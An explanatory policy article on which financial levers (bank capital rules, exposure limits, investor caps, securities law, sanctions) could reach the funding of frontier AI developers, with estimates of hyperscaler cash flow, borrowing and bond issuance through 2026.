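# Which AI developers financial levers can and cannot reach

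## Who pays for frontier AI, and which money is regulated

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Training requires large numbers of specialized chips in data centers that use a great deal of electricity. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that a 200-megawatt campus draws as much electricity as 150,000 to 200,000 American homes. Somebody has to pay for the chips, the buildings and the grid connection well before revenue from the models covers the cost.

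Through 2024, large technology companies funded most frontier AI development with earnings from their existing businesses, according to Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?*. Outside lenders have since joined them on a large scale. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the US Federal Reserve found new debt tied to advanced computing had passed $680 billion by October 2026, about five times the total for all of 2023.

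Financial authorities already regulate much of this outside money, for reasons unrelated to AI. They want banks to stay solvent, insurers to pay claims and investors to know what they are buying. A government that wanted to slow AI development could try to use the same powers over developers' funding. Such a rule or order is a financial lever. It affects developers by changing who may fund them, on what terms, or through which payment channels. Its reach is how far it binds the money a developer actually uses.

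### Equity, debt, leases and retained cash

Equity is a share of ownership in a company. The company does not have to repay investors who buy equity, but they gain if their shares become more valuable. Debt is money the company must repay, normally with interest. A bond is debt that investors can trade, while a private loan usually stays with the fund or bank that made it.

A lease is a contract to pay for the use of something that another company owns. Leasing still depends on finance, because the owner has to raise the purchase price, usually by borrowing most of it. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution that serves central banks, describes the common arrangement. A separate company, called a special purpose vehicle (SPV), acquires the data center and borrows against it. A technology company then commits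 to years of rent, which the SPV uses to make its debt payments. The BIS paper calls this "shadow borrowing" because the commitment works much like a debt but mostly stays off the tenant's balance sheet.

Retained cash is profit that a company keeps instead of paying out to its shareholders. Unlike the other forms of funding, it does not depend on an outsider agreeing to supply it.

The funding a developer can use depends on what kind of company it is. The hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, in most accounts Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. They have good credit ratings and large revenues from other businesses. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are newer companies that buy AI chips, largely with borrowed money, and rent them out. Some hyperscalers are also frontier developers (Alphabet owns Google DeepMind), whereas OpenAI and Anthropic grew as customers of the cloud companies.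 In March 2026 Van Nieuwerburgh noted that neither had a public credit rating or could have supported large infrastructure borrowing alone. By buying capacity from hyperscalers, they were in effect relying on a stronger company's credit.

### From a pension contribution to a training run

Take a dollar that a schoolteacher pays into a pension. One route from there to a frontier model runs as follows:

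1. The pension fund commits the dollar to a private credit fund, which makes loans outside the banking system. The pension fund is a limited partner: it supplies money and leaves the management to others.
2. The private credit fund lends the dollar to an SPV that is building a data center.
3. The SPV spends it on construction and leases the finished building to a hyperscaler.
4. The hyperscaler fills the building with chips and sells computing time to a developer under a cloud contract.
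5. The developer uses that time to train a model.

Payment then runs the other way. The developer's cloud fees help the hyperscaler pay rent, the SPV uses the rent to pay interest, and the fund passes its earnings to the pension.

In this invented example, the teacher's dollar never enters the developer's bank account. A real deal worked the same way. In June 2026 the asset managers Apollo and Blackstone created an SPV to raise $35 billion of debt for Anthropic's computing capacity. According to Chicago Booth, the SPV bought the chips and leased them to Anthropic, so the debt stayed off Anthropic's books. Broadcom, which makes the chips, promised to cover the shortfall if the lease payments stopped and the chips then sold for less than the outstanding debt. Senior lenders therefore charged interest close to Broadcom's own borrowing rate. A rule limiting "loans to AI developers" would miss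 this deal unless its drafters had accounted for chip owners, tenants and guarantors.

Some money reaches developers by shorter routes. A sovereign wealth fund, which is a state-owned investment fund, can buy shares in a developer directly. Alphabet can spend its advertising revenue on its own data centers and train its models there, with no saver, fund or lender involved.

### Four kinds of financial lever

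The most familiar levers are rules on lenders, especially banks. A capital requirement makes a bank fund part of each loan with its shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors do. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Regulatory Changes to Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) notes that capital is a relatively expensive source of funding for banks. A higher requirement therefore makes a loan more expensive.

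Suppose that a bank lends $100 million to a data-center owner, that its shareholders expect 12% a year and that its depositors accept 4%. Under a 10% capital requirement, the annual cost of funding the loan is

0.10 × 12% + 0.90 × 4% = 4.8%.

If the regulator doubles the requirement to 20%, the cost becomes

0.20 × 12% + 0.80 × 4% = 5.6%.

A borrower who bears the whole difference pays an extra $800,000 a year. The real effect could be smaller, because shareholders in a safer bank might accept less than 12%.

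An extra 0.8 percentage points would probably not stop the strongest borrowers. Van Nieuwerburgh calculates that when Meta put its Hyperion data center into a separate company, that company borrowed at a rate at least one point above what Meta would probably have paid on its own bonds. Meta chose to accept that cost to protect its credit rating and share price. A neocloud that already pays high interest would probably have less room to absorb the increase. US policy is also moving in the opposite direction. Since 2025, bank regulators have issued and proposed rules that would, on net, reduce the capital banks must hold.

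An exposure limit restricts how much a bank can lend to one borrower, rather than making the loan more expensive. *Large exposures*, a standard from the Basel Committee, which sets international rules for bank supervision, caps a bank's total exposure to one borrower at 25% of its Tier 1 capital, the highest-quality layer of its loss-absorbing funds. To prevent borrowers from avoiding the cap by splitting into several companies, banks must add together the debts of "connected" borrowers. One sign of connection is that half or more of one company's receipts come from the other. The standard gives the example of a landlord and a tenant who pays much of the rent, and many data-center special-purpose vehicles (SPVs) fit that description. But a bank may treat the two separately if it can show its supervisor that the landlord would find another tenant in reasonable time.

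The United States has had limits of this kind since 1863. In 1982, Congress raised the basic limit for national banks from 10% to 15% of capital and surplus (Federal Register, 1995). All such limits apply to each bank separately. Under the Basel cap, a bank with $100 billion of Tier 1 capital can lend $25 billion to one group, and nine more banks of the same size can each lend that group another $25 billion. The rule spreads a large borrower's debt across more banks without capping the total.

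A second kind of lever limits what institutional investors, such as insurers and pension funds, may own. For example, a US state could cap the share of a life insurer's assets held in data-center debt, since states do most of the regulating of insurance in the US. Fortune's *AI data center boom sparks fears of glut amid lending frenzy* (2025) describes how borrowers divide this debt into slices of differing risk, which insurers and pension funds then buy. But Berry (2026) reported in *Is private credit a $2 trillion-dollar insurance timebomb?* that life insurers have moved long-term obligations to policyholders into offshore reinsurers and captive subsidiaries. When the assets behind those policies move too, a cap written by one state covers less of the money.

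Securities law governs the sale of shares, bonds and similar claims. In the US, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces it. A company that wants to sell shares to the public must first publish its accounts and main risks, and the SEC could, for example, require an AI developer to set out its long-term computing commitments in detail. Van Nieuwerburgh recommends fuller disclosure of lease options and guarantees, for the sake of investors and regulators. Disclosure can make it more expensive for a company to raise money if investors dislike what they read. But the SEC has no general power to refuse an offering because the company's product is dangerous to society. A developer that sells its shares privately to large investors also avoids most of the disclosure requirements.

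Finally, a government can restrict payments. If the US Treasury puts a foreign AI company on its main sanctions list, American banks must block that company's transactions. This also affects companies that don't bank in the US, because most dollar payments between banks pass through institutions under US jurisdiction, a process called dollar clearing. The other levers act on whoever supplies the money, so they don't reach a company that spends its own profits. A payment restriction can block that spending too. However, the US uses sanctions mainly against foreign targets, and the frontier developers named so far are American or American-owned.

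Legislatures gave supervisors all these banking powers for stated purposes, and slowing a technology is not one of them. The US lending-limit regulation, in eCFR's *Lending Limits* (1995), exists to protect the safety and soundness of banks and savings associations, so a supervisor who tightened it against AI borrowers would have to argue that the loans endangered the banks. The supervisor could make that argument while AI debt looks risky, but it would weaken as the borrowers became more creditworthy, regardless of what their models can do.

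### Two questions for every source of money

How much a financial lever can affect a source of funding depends on whether the money passes through an institution that a financial authority governs, and whether the developer could replace the money if the authority cut it off.

"Governs" covers very different powers, so an account of who governs AI funding has to specify the power as well as the institution. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Financial Services* (2025) explains that US regulators' jurisdiction typically follows the type of charter a firm holds, not the activity it performs, so two firms can make the same loan under different rules. A bank that lends to a data center faces capital requirements and exposure limits. The manager of a private credit fund may have to register with the SEC and report to it, but no equivalent of the bank capital rules applies to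 the fund's loan.

Money can also cross the regulatory perimeter, the line between institutions that a given set of rules binds and those it does not, more than once. The teacher's dollar started in a regulated pension fund and moved to a lightly regulated credit fund. Banks may then become involved again, since they provide funding lines to the vehicles that own data centers, as BIS notes. Similarly, the European Central Bank says in its *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that a fall in AI-related assets would not materially hurt euro area banks directly, but could reach them through their strong links with nonbank lenders. These links are useful to a government looking for leverage, because a supervisor with no power over a credit fund may still have power over the bank that lends to it.

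Whether a developer can replace lost funding depends on how much it needs, how soon, and at what price. A hyperscaler that loses access to one kind of loan can issue bonds, sign a lease or draw on its profits. A neocloud whose debts fall due next year has fewer choices and less time. A young developer might replace a small loan with equity within weeks but find no substitute for a very large one. A financial lever restrains a developer only to the extent that the money passes through regulated parties and the developer cannot find enough elsewhere.

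### Leakage and displacement

Attempts to restrain AI developers through finance can fail in two ways. One is leakage, in which the same developer gets its money from a lender that the rule does not bind. In an invented example, a developer called Alder needs $5 billion for a data center, and a group of banks offers it a loan at 7%. When the bank regulator raises the capital requirement for such loans, the banks withdraw and a private credit fund lends the money at 8%. Alder pays $50 million more a year in interest and trains its model on schedule. Lending to heavily indebted companies shifted in much the same way after US regulators tightened their guidance to banks in 2013.

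Now suppose the legislature extends the rule to private credit funds, and Alder, unable to find another lender, cancels the data center. The chips it would have bought go to Birch, a rival whose parent company pays in cash or which operates in a country where the rule doesn't apply. Some of Alder's researchers follow. Four months after Alder would have finished, Birch trains an equally capable model. This is an example of displacement, because the rule stopped Alder but the development moved to Birch.

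A regulator could detect the leakage from lending records, which would show Alder borrowing from a fund instead of a bank. The same records would be little help in detecting the displacement. Alder's borrowing did fall, so a regulator who looked only at credit data would count the policy a success. To detect the displacement, the regulator would have to look at which developers are training which models.

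Leakage and displacement also need different remedies. An authority can respond to leakage by widening the perimeter, as the legislature did here, though each extension requires legal powers and staff. To counter displacement, it needs either the cooperation of other governments or a lever that also reaches companies with their own cash. Closing the leaks can make displacement worse, because a developer has no reason to give up its place to a rival while it can still borrow at 8%. If the aim is to gain time, displacement to a slower developer still achieves part of it, as with the four months here. How much it achieves depends on how far behind the next developer is and whether it takes more or less care than the one it replaces.

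## How much of the spending each funding source covers

A rule on bonds or loans can restrain AI developers only to the extent that they depend on that type of funding. Company accounts do not show how dependent they are, because large technology companies report AI together with their other businesses (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*). Any breakdown of the funding is therefore an estimate, and published estimates differ widely, mostly because they count different things.

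### The accounting identity

Most of the money goes into capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips. A company has only a few ways to pay for it, so for any year or quarter:

capex = operating cash flow + net borrowing + net new equity + cash drawn down

Operating cash flow is the cash a company's business produces before any investment. Net borrowing is new debt minus repayments. Net new equity is money from selling shares minus dividends and buybacks. The last term, the existing cash the company uses, is negative if the company adds to its cash instead.

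The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis has published averages that show the identity at work. They cover large US data-center builders from late 2024 to mid-2026, according to EconoTimes' *Data center builders rely more on debt, St. Louis Fed paper says* (2026). In billions of dollars per quarter:

197.5 (operating cash flow) + 30.2 (net borrowing) − 26.9 (payouts to shareholders) − 4.3 (added to cash) = 196.5

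The companies actually invested $196.4 billion, and rounding explains the difference. That figure seems to include spending on more than data centers. FactSet (2026), a financial data company, puts capital spending at the five largest hyperscalers at about $490 billion in the year to May 2026, an average of roughly $122 billion a quarter.

Operating cash flow slightly exceeded investment, so one could say that the companies funded all their investment themselves and borrowed to pay shareholders. One could also say that they paid shareholders out of cash flow and borrowed 15% of what they invested. The accounts can't show which is right, because the companies pool money from both sources. If they had paid shareholders nothing, they could have made the same investments with only $3.3 billion of net borrowing a quarter. A regulator that limited their borrowing might therefore reduce buybacks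 long before it reduced the number of chips they bought.

### Leased data centers, neoclouds and developers

When a hyperscaler leases a data center, the construction cost is capex for the landlord, usually a special-purpose vehicle, and not for the hyperscaler. An estimate that includes leased capacity therefore needs a second accounting identity for the landlord.

Neoclouds draw on the same funding sources as hyperscalers, but borrowing covers far more of their spending. CoreWeave's fixed payments for 2026 come to 149% of its operating cash flow, according to a July 2026 analysis by the broker China Securities, which 鲍 discusses in *谁将为AI超级周期买单？*.

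A developer that rents its computing buys few long-lived assets, so its version deals mainly with running costs:

computing bill + salaries and other costs = revenue + net borrowing + new equity + cash drawn down

The industry's total capex is the sum of capex by hyperscalers, landlords and neoclouds. It excludes developers' computing bills, because those pay for the use of chips that one of these other companies has already bought.

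It is unclear how much the landlords and neoclouds add. FactSet expects the five hyperscalers to spend more than $690 billion in cash on capex in their 2026 fiscal years. Company guidance for the calendar year comes to nearly $800 billion, partly because it includes finance leases, which accountants treat much like purchases on credit. Epoch AI, a research group, leaves these leases out of its comparison of capex and cash flow because signing one takes little cash. Bahure, in *The economics of the AI boom*, adds off-balance-sheet financing and gets $786 billion for 2026, about a fifth above headline capex. This total is close to the companies' guidance but includes different items.

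China Securities forecasts $4.51 trillion of spending on AI infrastructure worldwide over four years. It expects hyperscalers to spend $2.93 trillion of that, neoclouds $248 billion and other companies $1.33 trillion. On these two estimates, the hyperscalers' own capex is 65% to 83% of the total.

### Counting the same dollar twice

Suppose a developer raises $10 billion from venture funds and pays all of it to a cloud company for computing. The cloud company spends $4 billion on electricity and staff and the remaining $6 billion on chips. Adding the $10 billion of venture money to $6 billion of cloud cash flow would count the $6 billion twice, because it came from the venture funds. The total would be $16 billion of funding, although the cloud company bought only $6 billion of chips.

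Funding can also be circular. If the cloud company supplied half of the developer's $10 billion, some of its revenue is its own money coming back. Carpinelli and colleagues note that Microsoft invested over $13 billion in OpenAI between 2019 and 2023, while OpenAI rented computing from it. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic, which runs its models largely on Amazon's cloud. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes AI financing as increasingly "complex, circular and opaque", and the ECB warns that circular financing makes real demand hard to gauge.

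To avoid double counting, an estimate should count money only where it enters the industry, from customers, lenders or shareholders. Few published breakdowns do this, because a hyperscaler's operating cash flow includes payments both from customers who use their own earnings and from developers who use investors' money. FactSet finds that dependence on OpenAI and Anthropic as customers is a concern across the hyperscalers. The hyperscalers' cash flow therefore depends partly on outside finance, and some of it would also disappear if developers could no longer raise equity.

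### New debt and debt outstanding

The broadest official count of new debt for advanced computing comes from the Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* of November 13, 2026, which put it at more than $680 billion by October. Lichtenberg reported that the total for all of 2023 was $130 billion. Among nonfinancial companies with investment-grade (low-risk) credit ratings, advanced computing's share of new debt rose from less than 6% in 2023 to about 31% in 2026. Public debt outstanding for advanced computing had passed $1.1 trillion. Technology companies with investment-grade ratings issued most of the new debt, according to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026).

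EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) explains that the Fed's figure for new debt includes public deals and Rule 144A securities, which companies sell privately but large institutions can then trade among themselves. The figure excludes private placements under Section 4(a)(2) of the US Securities Act, in which a borrower deals directly with a small number of investors, so it misses some private credit. It also leaves out more than $3 trillion of future leases, guarantees and purchase commitments.

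New debt is what companies borrow during a period, while debt outstanding is what they owe on a given date. A company might owe $100 billion in January, then issue $40 billion of bonds during the year, repay $15 billion of old ones and spend $200 billion on data centers. It would end the year owing $125 billion, but after repayments, borrowing would have provided only $25 billion, or 12.5% of the spending. Using the bonds issued instead would give 20%, and using the debt outstanding at the end of the year would give 62.5%.

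The actual debt totals also don't show how much borrowing paid for hyperscalers' data centers this year. The $1.1 trillion outstanding is more than the five hyperscalers will spend on capex in 2026, but companies borrowed much of it in earlier years. The $680 billion of new debt can't all have paid for their data centers either. China Securities expects the five to spend about $780 billion in 2026 and to produce about $650 billion of operating cash flow, which leaves a gap of about $130 billion before dividends and buybacks. The rest of the new debt must have gone to other companies or toward repaying older debt, paying shareholders or holding cash for later.

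Narrower definitions produce much smaller totals:

- Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together account for $228 billion to $296 billion of bonds in 2026, according to an estimate that EconoTimes reported.
- Investment-grade AI bonds from all companies come to about $368 billion in the same article.
- Goldman Sachs was tracking nearly $500 billion of AI-related debt in August, according to Digital Wealth News' *The AI Investment Story Moves from Equity to Debt*.
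- Morgan Stanley, with a broader definition, forecast nearly $570 billion for the full year, as Reuters' *Global AI debt issuance to top $500 billion in 2026* (2026) reported.

Estimates of outstanding debt are also hard to compare. Chicago Booth lists about $520 billion of hyperscaler bonds, $250 billion of project finance, $200 billion of private credit (the author's own estimate), $60 billion of infrastructure and asset-backed securities, and $35 billion of loans secured on chips and other assets. The total, about $1.07 trillion, is close to the Fed's $1.1 trillion, but the two may not cover the same debt. The Fed's figure is for public debt, and nearly half of Chicago Booth's total is project finance, private credit and chip loans. If the Fed left out most of those loans, total AI debt is well above either number.

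### The average dollar and the next dollar

Suppose a company has $100 billion of operating cash flow and spends all of it on data centers. The next year its cash flow rises to $120 billion and it spends $150 billion, borrowing the other $30 billion. Cash flow covers 80% of that year's spending, which is its average share. But spending rose by $50 billion and cash flow by only $20 billion, so borrowing covered 60% of the increase, which is its marginal share.

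A ban on borrowing would cut this company's spending from $150 billion to $120 billion, which is still 20% more than it spent the year before. A regulator might underestimate that effect by looking only at lending's average share of spending, or overestimate it by looking only at lending's share at the margin.

Epoch AI finds that hyperscalers' cash capex has been growing about 70% a year and their operating cash flow about 23%. If both trends continued, capex would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, though the date shifts by about a quarter depending on the starting point chosen. Econbrowser's *Pecking Order and AI Capex Spending* (2026) explains that companies tend to use their own cash first and turn to outside investors when it runs out. Higher bond yields barely affected hyperscalers' plans while they had cash to spare, but now they might. A financial lever that raises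 borrowing costs could therefore affect hyperscalers more in 2026 than it would have in 2024.

The marginal share is much harder to estimate. The Next Web (2026) cites forecasts that capex at the five companies will rise by about $534 billion between 2025 and 2027 and operating cash flow by about $340 billion. On those numbers, cash flow could cover at most 64% of the increase. After the October earnings reports, analysts then added $189 billion to their capex forecasts for 2026 to 2028 and only $102 billion to their cash flow forecasts, according to 金融界's *5.8万亿美元砸向AI！五大云厂商资本开支将耗尽经营现金流，2028年净债务预测翻倍* (2026). Cash flow would cover 54% of that extra spending.

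The share is far lower in the China Securities figures, where capex rises from $412 billion in 2025 to $780 billion in 2026 and operating cash flow rises from about $605 billion to $650 billion. The growth in cash flow covers 12% of the growth in capex. If cash flow reached $700 billion in 2026 instead, this marginal share would more than double, to 26%, while the average share (total cash flow divided by total capex) would rise only from 83% to 90%. Because small forecasting errors have a large effect on marginal shares, a single estimate of one is not a sound basis for policy.

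If a rule blocks one source of funding, companies can also switch to another. The five companies spent about $95 billion on share buybacks in 2025, according to China Securities, and could stop those before cancelling a data center.

### The funding mix in 2026

Older estimates of the funding mix are out of date. In February 2026 the Dallas Fed wrote that hyperscalers appeared to have paid for a significant portion of AI investment since 2023 out of retained cash. An earlier Morgan Stanley forecast for data centers through 2028 totaled $2.9 trillion, including $1.4 trillion from hyperscalers' cash flow, according to Aigazine. The forecast put private credit at about $800 billion and additional investment-grade technology bonds at only about $200 billion. But hyperscalers issued about $120 billion of bonds in 2025 and more than that in the first half of 2026, so they had roughly reached that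 $200 billion by mid-2026.

The ranges in the table below start from the hyperscalers' own capex. If their operating cash flow is $650 billion and they pay 13.6% of it to shareholders, as in the St. Louis data, the remainder covers 72% of $780 billion in capex. The bank UBS expects capex to take close to 100% of operating cash flow, according to International Finance, in which case the remainder would cover about 86% of capex. Borrowing covers 15% of investment based on the St. Louis data, while FactSet finds that the increase in debt equaled 32% of capex in the year to mid-2026.

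New equity comes mainly from Alphabet's $84.75 billion share sale in June 2026. Alphabet set aside $44.75 billion of it for general purposes such as AI capex. Most of the rest covers taxes on employees' share awards, which leaves Alphabet with more of its own cash to invest.

The second column is based on the estimate that hyperscalers' own capex is 65% to 83% of total spending, and on a guess that landlords, neoclouds and other builders borrow 70% to 90% of what they spend.

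| Source of money | Share of the five hyperscalers' own capex | Share of all AI infrastructure spending | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' operating cash flow, after payouts | 65–85% | 40–70% | Inferred from measured payouts and 2026 forecasts |
| Hyperscalers' net borrowing | 15–35% | 10–30% | First column measured to mid-2026; second inferred |
| Hyperscalers' new equity | 6–12% | 4–10% | Share sale measured; shares inferred |
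| Hyperscalers' cash drawn down | About zero | About zero | Measured to mid-2026, when they were still adding cash |
| Borrowing by landlords, neoclouds and others | Not included | 10–30% | Inferred |
| Equity in landlords, neoclouds and others | Not included | 2–10% | Inferred |
| Venture money in developers | Already in cash flow | Mostly in cash flow | Amount unknown |

The shares must add up to 100%, so the high ends of the ranges cannot all be right. Cash flow may cover much less of the spending at Chinese companies, which are not among the five hyperscalers. At Alibaba, it covered about a third of capex in the second quarter of 2026, based on figures in 虎嗅网's *大厂AI竞赛，从技术周期走进资本周期* (2026).

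### Training and serving users

The table combines spending on frontier training and research with spending on serving, which means running finished models for users. There is no sound basis for a percentage split between the two. Hyperscalers do not report AI revenue separately from ordinary cloud revenue, and Carpinelli and colleagues think ordinary services probably still bring in most of the combined revenue. S&P Global (2026) reports an expectation that serving will eventually earn more than training, but that forecasts revenue and does not measure how companies use their chips. FactSet breaks down capex by type of equipment, with processors and servers making up about 60% of hyperscalers' data-center spending in 2026.

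The split between training and serving users matters because a developer can move many of its chips from one use to the other. A developer might rent 100,000 chips, using 40,000 for training and research and 60,000 to serve users. If a new lending rule forced its cloud supplier to cancel an expansion, leaving the developer with 80,000 chips, it could keep all 40,000 on training and lose a third of its serving capacity, along with the revenue. It could also keep serving all its customers and cut training by half. A 20% loss of computing could therefore reduce training by anything from nothing to 50%, depending on how long the developer can afford to turn customers away.

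## The cash and bonds of the largest cloud companies

The biggest source of money for AI infrastructure is also the hardest for a financial authority to reach. When Alphabet buys chips with its advertising revenue, it takes out no loan that a capital requirement could make more expensive and issues no new security that the SEC could regulate. It may keep the cash in a bank beforehand, but banking rules govern what the bank does with a deposit, not what the depositor buys. Unless a government restricts payments, the company's board decides whether to buy the chips.

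Some of this cash comes from developers that depend on investors. *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit* (Herrera, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud by April 2036, and that Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic. But cutting off a developer's funding would be a slow and uncertain way to restrain Amazon, and authorities have a more direct one in Amazon's need to borrow.

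### When spending overtook cash flow

Free cash flow is a company's operating cash flow minus capex. When it turns negative, the company has to borrow, sell shares or draw on its reserves to keep spending.

In June 2026 Epoch AI put that moment around the third quarter of the year for the five hyperscalers as a group. It had fitted one constant growth rate to their quarterly operating cash flow and another to their cash capex, using SEC filings from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. With capex growing 70% a year and cash flow 23%, the ratio of capex to cash flow rises by 1.70 ÷ 1.23 = 1.38, or 38% a year. If capex is now a fraction *r* of cash flow, the two meet after

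t = ln(1/r) ÷ ln(1.38) years.

For companies spending 90% of their cash flow, that is about four months. Bank of America's estimates, reported in GlobalCapital's *Hyperscaler hybrids*, imply almost exactly the same pace. They put the five companies' capex at 65% of operating cash flow in 2025 and around 90% in 2026.

Epoch AI's dates for the individual companies span more than two years. The table compares them with what the companies have since reported.

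| Company | Projected crossing | Free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Before mid-2026 | Already negative by July |
| Amazon | Around mid-2026 | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | First quarter of 2027 | −$9.1 billion |
| Meta | Third quarter of 2027 | Negative |
| Microsoft | Third quarter of 2028 | +$18.6 billion |

The figures for Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft come from the broker Huachuang Securities. The figures for Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft add up to about −$24 billion, and including Meta and Oracle would lower the total, so the projection for the group held up, but the dates for Alphabet and Meta were too late. *One Thing Is Clear about the AI Boom* (Richter, 2026) reports that Alphabet had already run about $6 billion short in the second quarter. That was three quarters before its projected date, and Meta was a year ahead of its own. Epoch AI extended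 past trends and did not model changes of plan, and Alphabet has since raised its 2026 capex guidance from $180–190 billion to $195–205 billion.

One bad quarter does not prove that a company's surplus is gone for good. Amazon takes in much of its cash in the fourth quarter, and adjusting for seasonality moves Epoch AI's date for the whole group back by about three months. FactSet notes that Microsoft uses finance leases more than the others do. Cash capex excludes these leases, so Microsoft's surplus looks larger than it otherwise would.

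The shortfall will probably grow before it shrinks. Alphabet has told investors to expect more than $300 billion of capex in 2027. *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (Brill, 2026) forecasts that the hyperscalers' combined free cash flow will bottom out at about −$200 billion that year and turn positive again by 2029. Brill runs investment-grade credit for the asset manager Invesco, which may own these companies' bonds. If the forecast is right, a rule that restricted borrowing would affect the hyperscalers most in 2027 and less each year after that.

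### Amazon with no outside money

Suppose that nobody had been willing to lend to Amazon or buy its shares in the third quarter of 2026, and that Amazon had refused to touch its reserves. Amazon (2026) generated $42.4 billion from its operations that quarter and spent $77.3 billion on property and equipment. To live within its cash flow, it would have had to cut that spending by

1 − (42.4 ÷ 77.3) = 45%.

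(The table shows a slightly smaller shortfall than these two figures do, because Amazon also received about $1.4 billion from incentives and from selling property.)

Over a full year, the necessary cut is much smaller. In the twelve months to September, Amazon's operating cash flow was $168.3 billion and its net spending on property and equipment was $210.7 billion, so cutting that spending by 20% would have let Amazon fund it from cash flow alone. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) puts Amazon's capital spending in all of 2025 at $128 billion. Without any access to the capital markets, Amazon could therefore still have spent 31% more than in 2025, though it would have lost just over half of its growth in spending.

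The effect on AI could be smaller or larger than these percentages suggest. Amazon's budget also pays for robots and satellites, which it could cut first. But it would have to repay any debts that came due, and it could save little by cutting payments to shareholders. Richter finds that buybacks have disappeared at all these companies except Microsoft, so most of the cushion that existed in 2025 is gone. On Amazon's October earnings call, chief executive Andy Jassy said the company could afford its plans, which include about $220 billion of capex in 2026 and significantly more in 2027.

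### Who handles a bond sale

A large company can sell bonds in a day. On Monday, November 2, 2026, Oracle registered a $10 billion sale with the SEC, offered the bonds to investors and set the final terms. It used an automatic shelf registration, as 智通财经's *甲骨文(ORCL.US)重返债市！拟发100亿美元债券，为AI基建“补血”* (2026) reports. Such a registration takes effect when the company files it, with no SEC review beforehand. The SEC introduced it by rule in 2005 for large, established companies and could narrow it the same way. Under a narrower rule, Oracle might have waited weeks for the SEC's staff to review its disclosures, but it could still have sold the bonds.

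Oracle's prospectus states that the bond money is for general corporate purposes, including capital spending, debt repayment, acquisitions, dividends and buybacks. Microsoft used similar wording for its own bonds. A rule against "AI bonds" would be easy to avoid if it relied on the stated purpose, since a company can assign the bond money to its old debts and buy chips with the cash it saves. To be effective, the rule would have to name the borrowers or apply to any company whose total spending on data centers passed some threshold.

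Before a company sells bonds, credit rating agencies judge how likely it is to repay them. Oracle expected ratings of Baa2 from Moody's, BBB from Fitch and BBB− from S&P, which is S&P's lowest investment-grade rating. The SEC supervises the agencies' record-keeping and conflicts of interest, but US law forbids it to regulate the substance of a rating, so it could not order S&P to treat AI spending as riskier.

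Underwriting banks then buy the bonds from the company and resell them to investors. Six managed Alphabet's August sale: Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Citigroup and Wells Fargo. The Federal Reserve supervises the parent companies of all six, which makes underwriting the step most concentrated under one regulator. But the banks normally hold the bonds only briefly, so a higher capital requirement would add little to the cost. Telling the banks to refuse the business would have a much larger effect, but the Fed would have to justify that on grounds of bank safety, which would be difficult when investors are competing to buy the bonds. Foreign underwriters could also replace the banks.

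The final buyers are spread across many more authorities.

| Buyer | Governing authority | What it could change | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers | Mainly US states | Raise the capital insurers must hold against these bonds, or cap holdings | States act separately |
| Pension funds | Labor Department for private employers' plans; state law for most public ones | Warn trustees against heavy AI holdings, or cap them | Thousands of separate funds |
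| Mutual funds | SEC, within limits set by Congress | Congress could lower the 5% cap on one issuer, which covers three-quarters of a diversified fund's assets | Broad bond funds rarely come near the cap |
| Foreign investors | Authorities in their own countries | Apply their own versions of these limits | The US cannot impose them |

No single group of buyers looks essential to the strongest borrowers. In August, Alphabet received $115 billion of orders for a bond sale of $20 billion to $25 billion. Real demand was lower, because investors often order more bonds than they want, expecting to receive only part of their order. Still, a rule that removed half the orders would have left Alphabet with more than twice what it wanted to borrow, though probably at a higher interest rate. Demand does have limits. FactSet reports that orders for an Amazon sale in mid-2026 were 2.5 times the amount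 on offer, down from 3.2 times in March.

The hyperscalers also make up a small part of the corporate bond market. American companies issued $1.9 trillion of bonds in the first eight months of 2026, according to industry figures cited by Brill. The five hyperscalers had sold $182 billion in the US by October 30, up from $93.3 billion in 2025 and less than $17 billion in 2024, according to Atkins (2026) in *Microsoft Returns to the Bond Market to Fuel Massive Capital Spending Plans*. A rule that tightened the whole market might affect other companies before it affected the hyperscalers. De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls, in *How AI debt financing impacts duration supply and interest rates*, think it conceivable that hyperscaler bonds will partly crowd out other investment-grade borrowers, including banks and other financial firms.

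### What Oracle and Microsoft pay

At the end of October 2026, Microsoft announced the pricing of $25 billion of notes, as dpa-AFX reported in *Microsoft Prices $25 Bln Of Senior Unsecured Notes Offering* (2026), and it expected to complete the sale on November 4. This was its first US investment-grade bond sale in more than nine years, according to Azhar's *Microsoft expects to raise $25 billion in US bond sale, source says* (2026). Yet Brill, writing on November 30, lists Microsoft as the only major hyperscaler that had not issued debt that year. His figures were probably out of date when they appeared. His totals for the other four companies add up to $158 billion, and adding Microsoft's $25 billion gives $183 billion, almost the same as Atkins's $182 billion.

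A bond's spread is the extra interest it pays above a US Treasury bond of similar length. Huachuang Securities puts the average spread at 2.91 percentage points on Oracle's $10 billion sale and 0.6 on Microsoft's. On $10 billion, the annual cost above Treasury rates is therefore

- Oracle: 2.91% × $10 billion = $291 million
- Microsoft: 0.60% × $10 billion = $60 million

Oracle pays $231 million more a year than it would at Microsoft's spread. The comparison is rough because Oracle's longest bonds run for 20 years and Microsoft's for 30.

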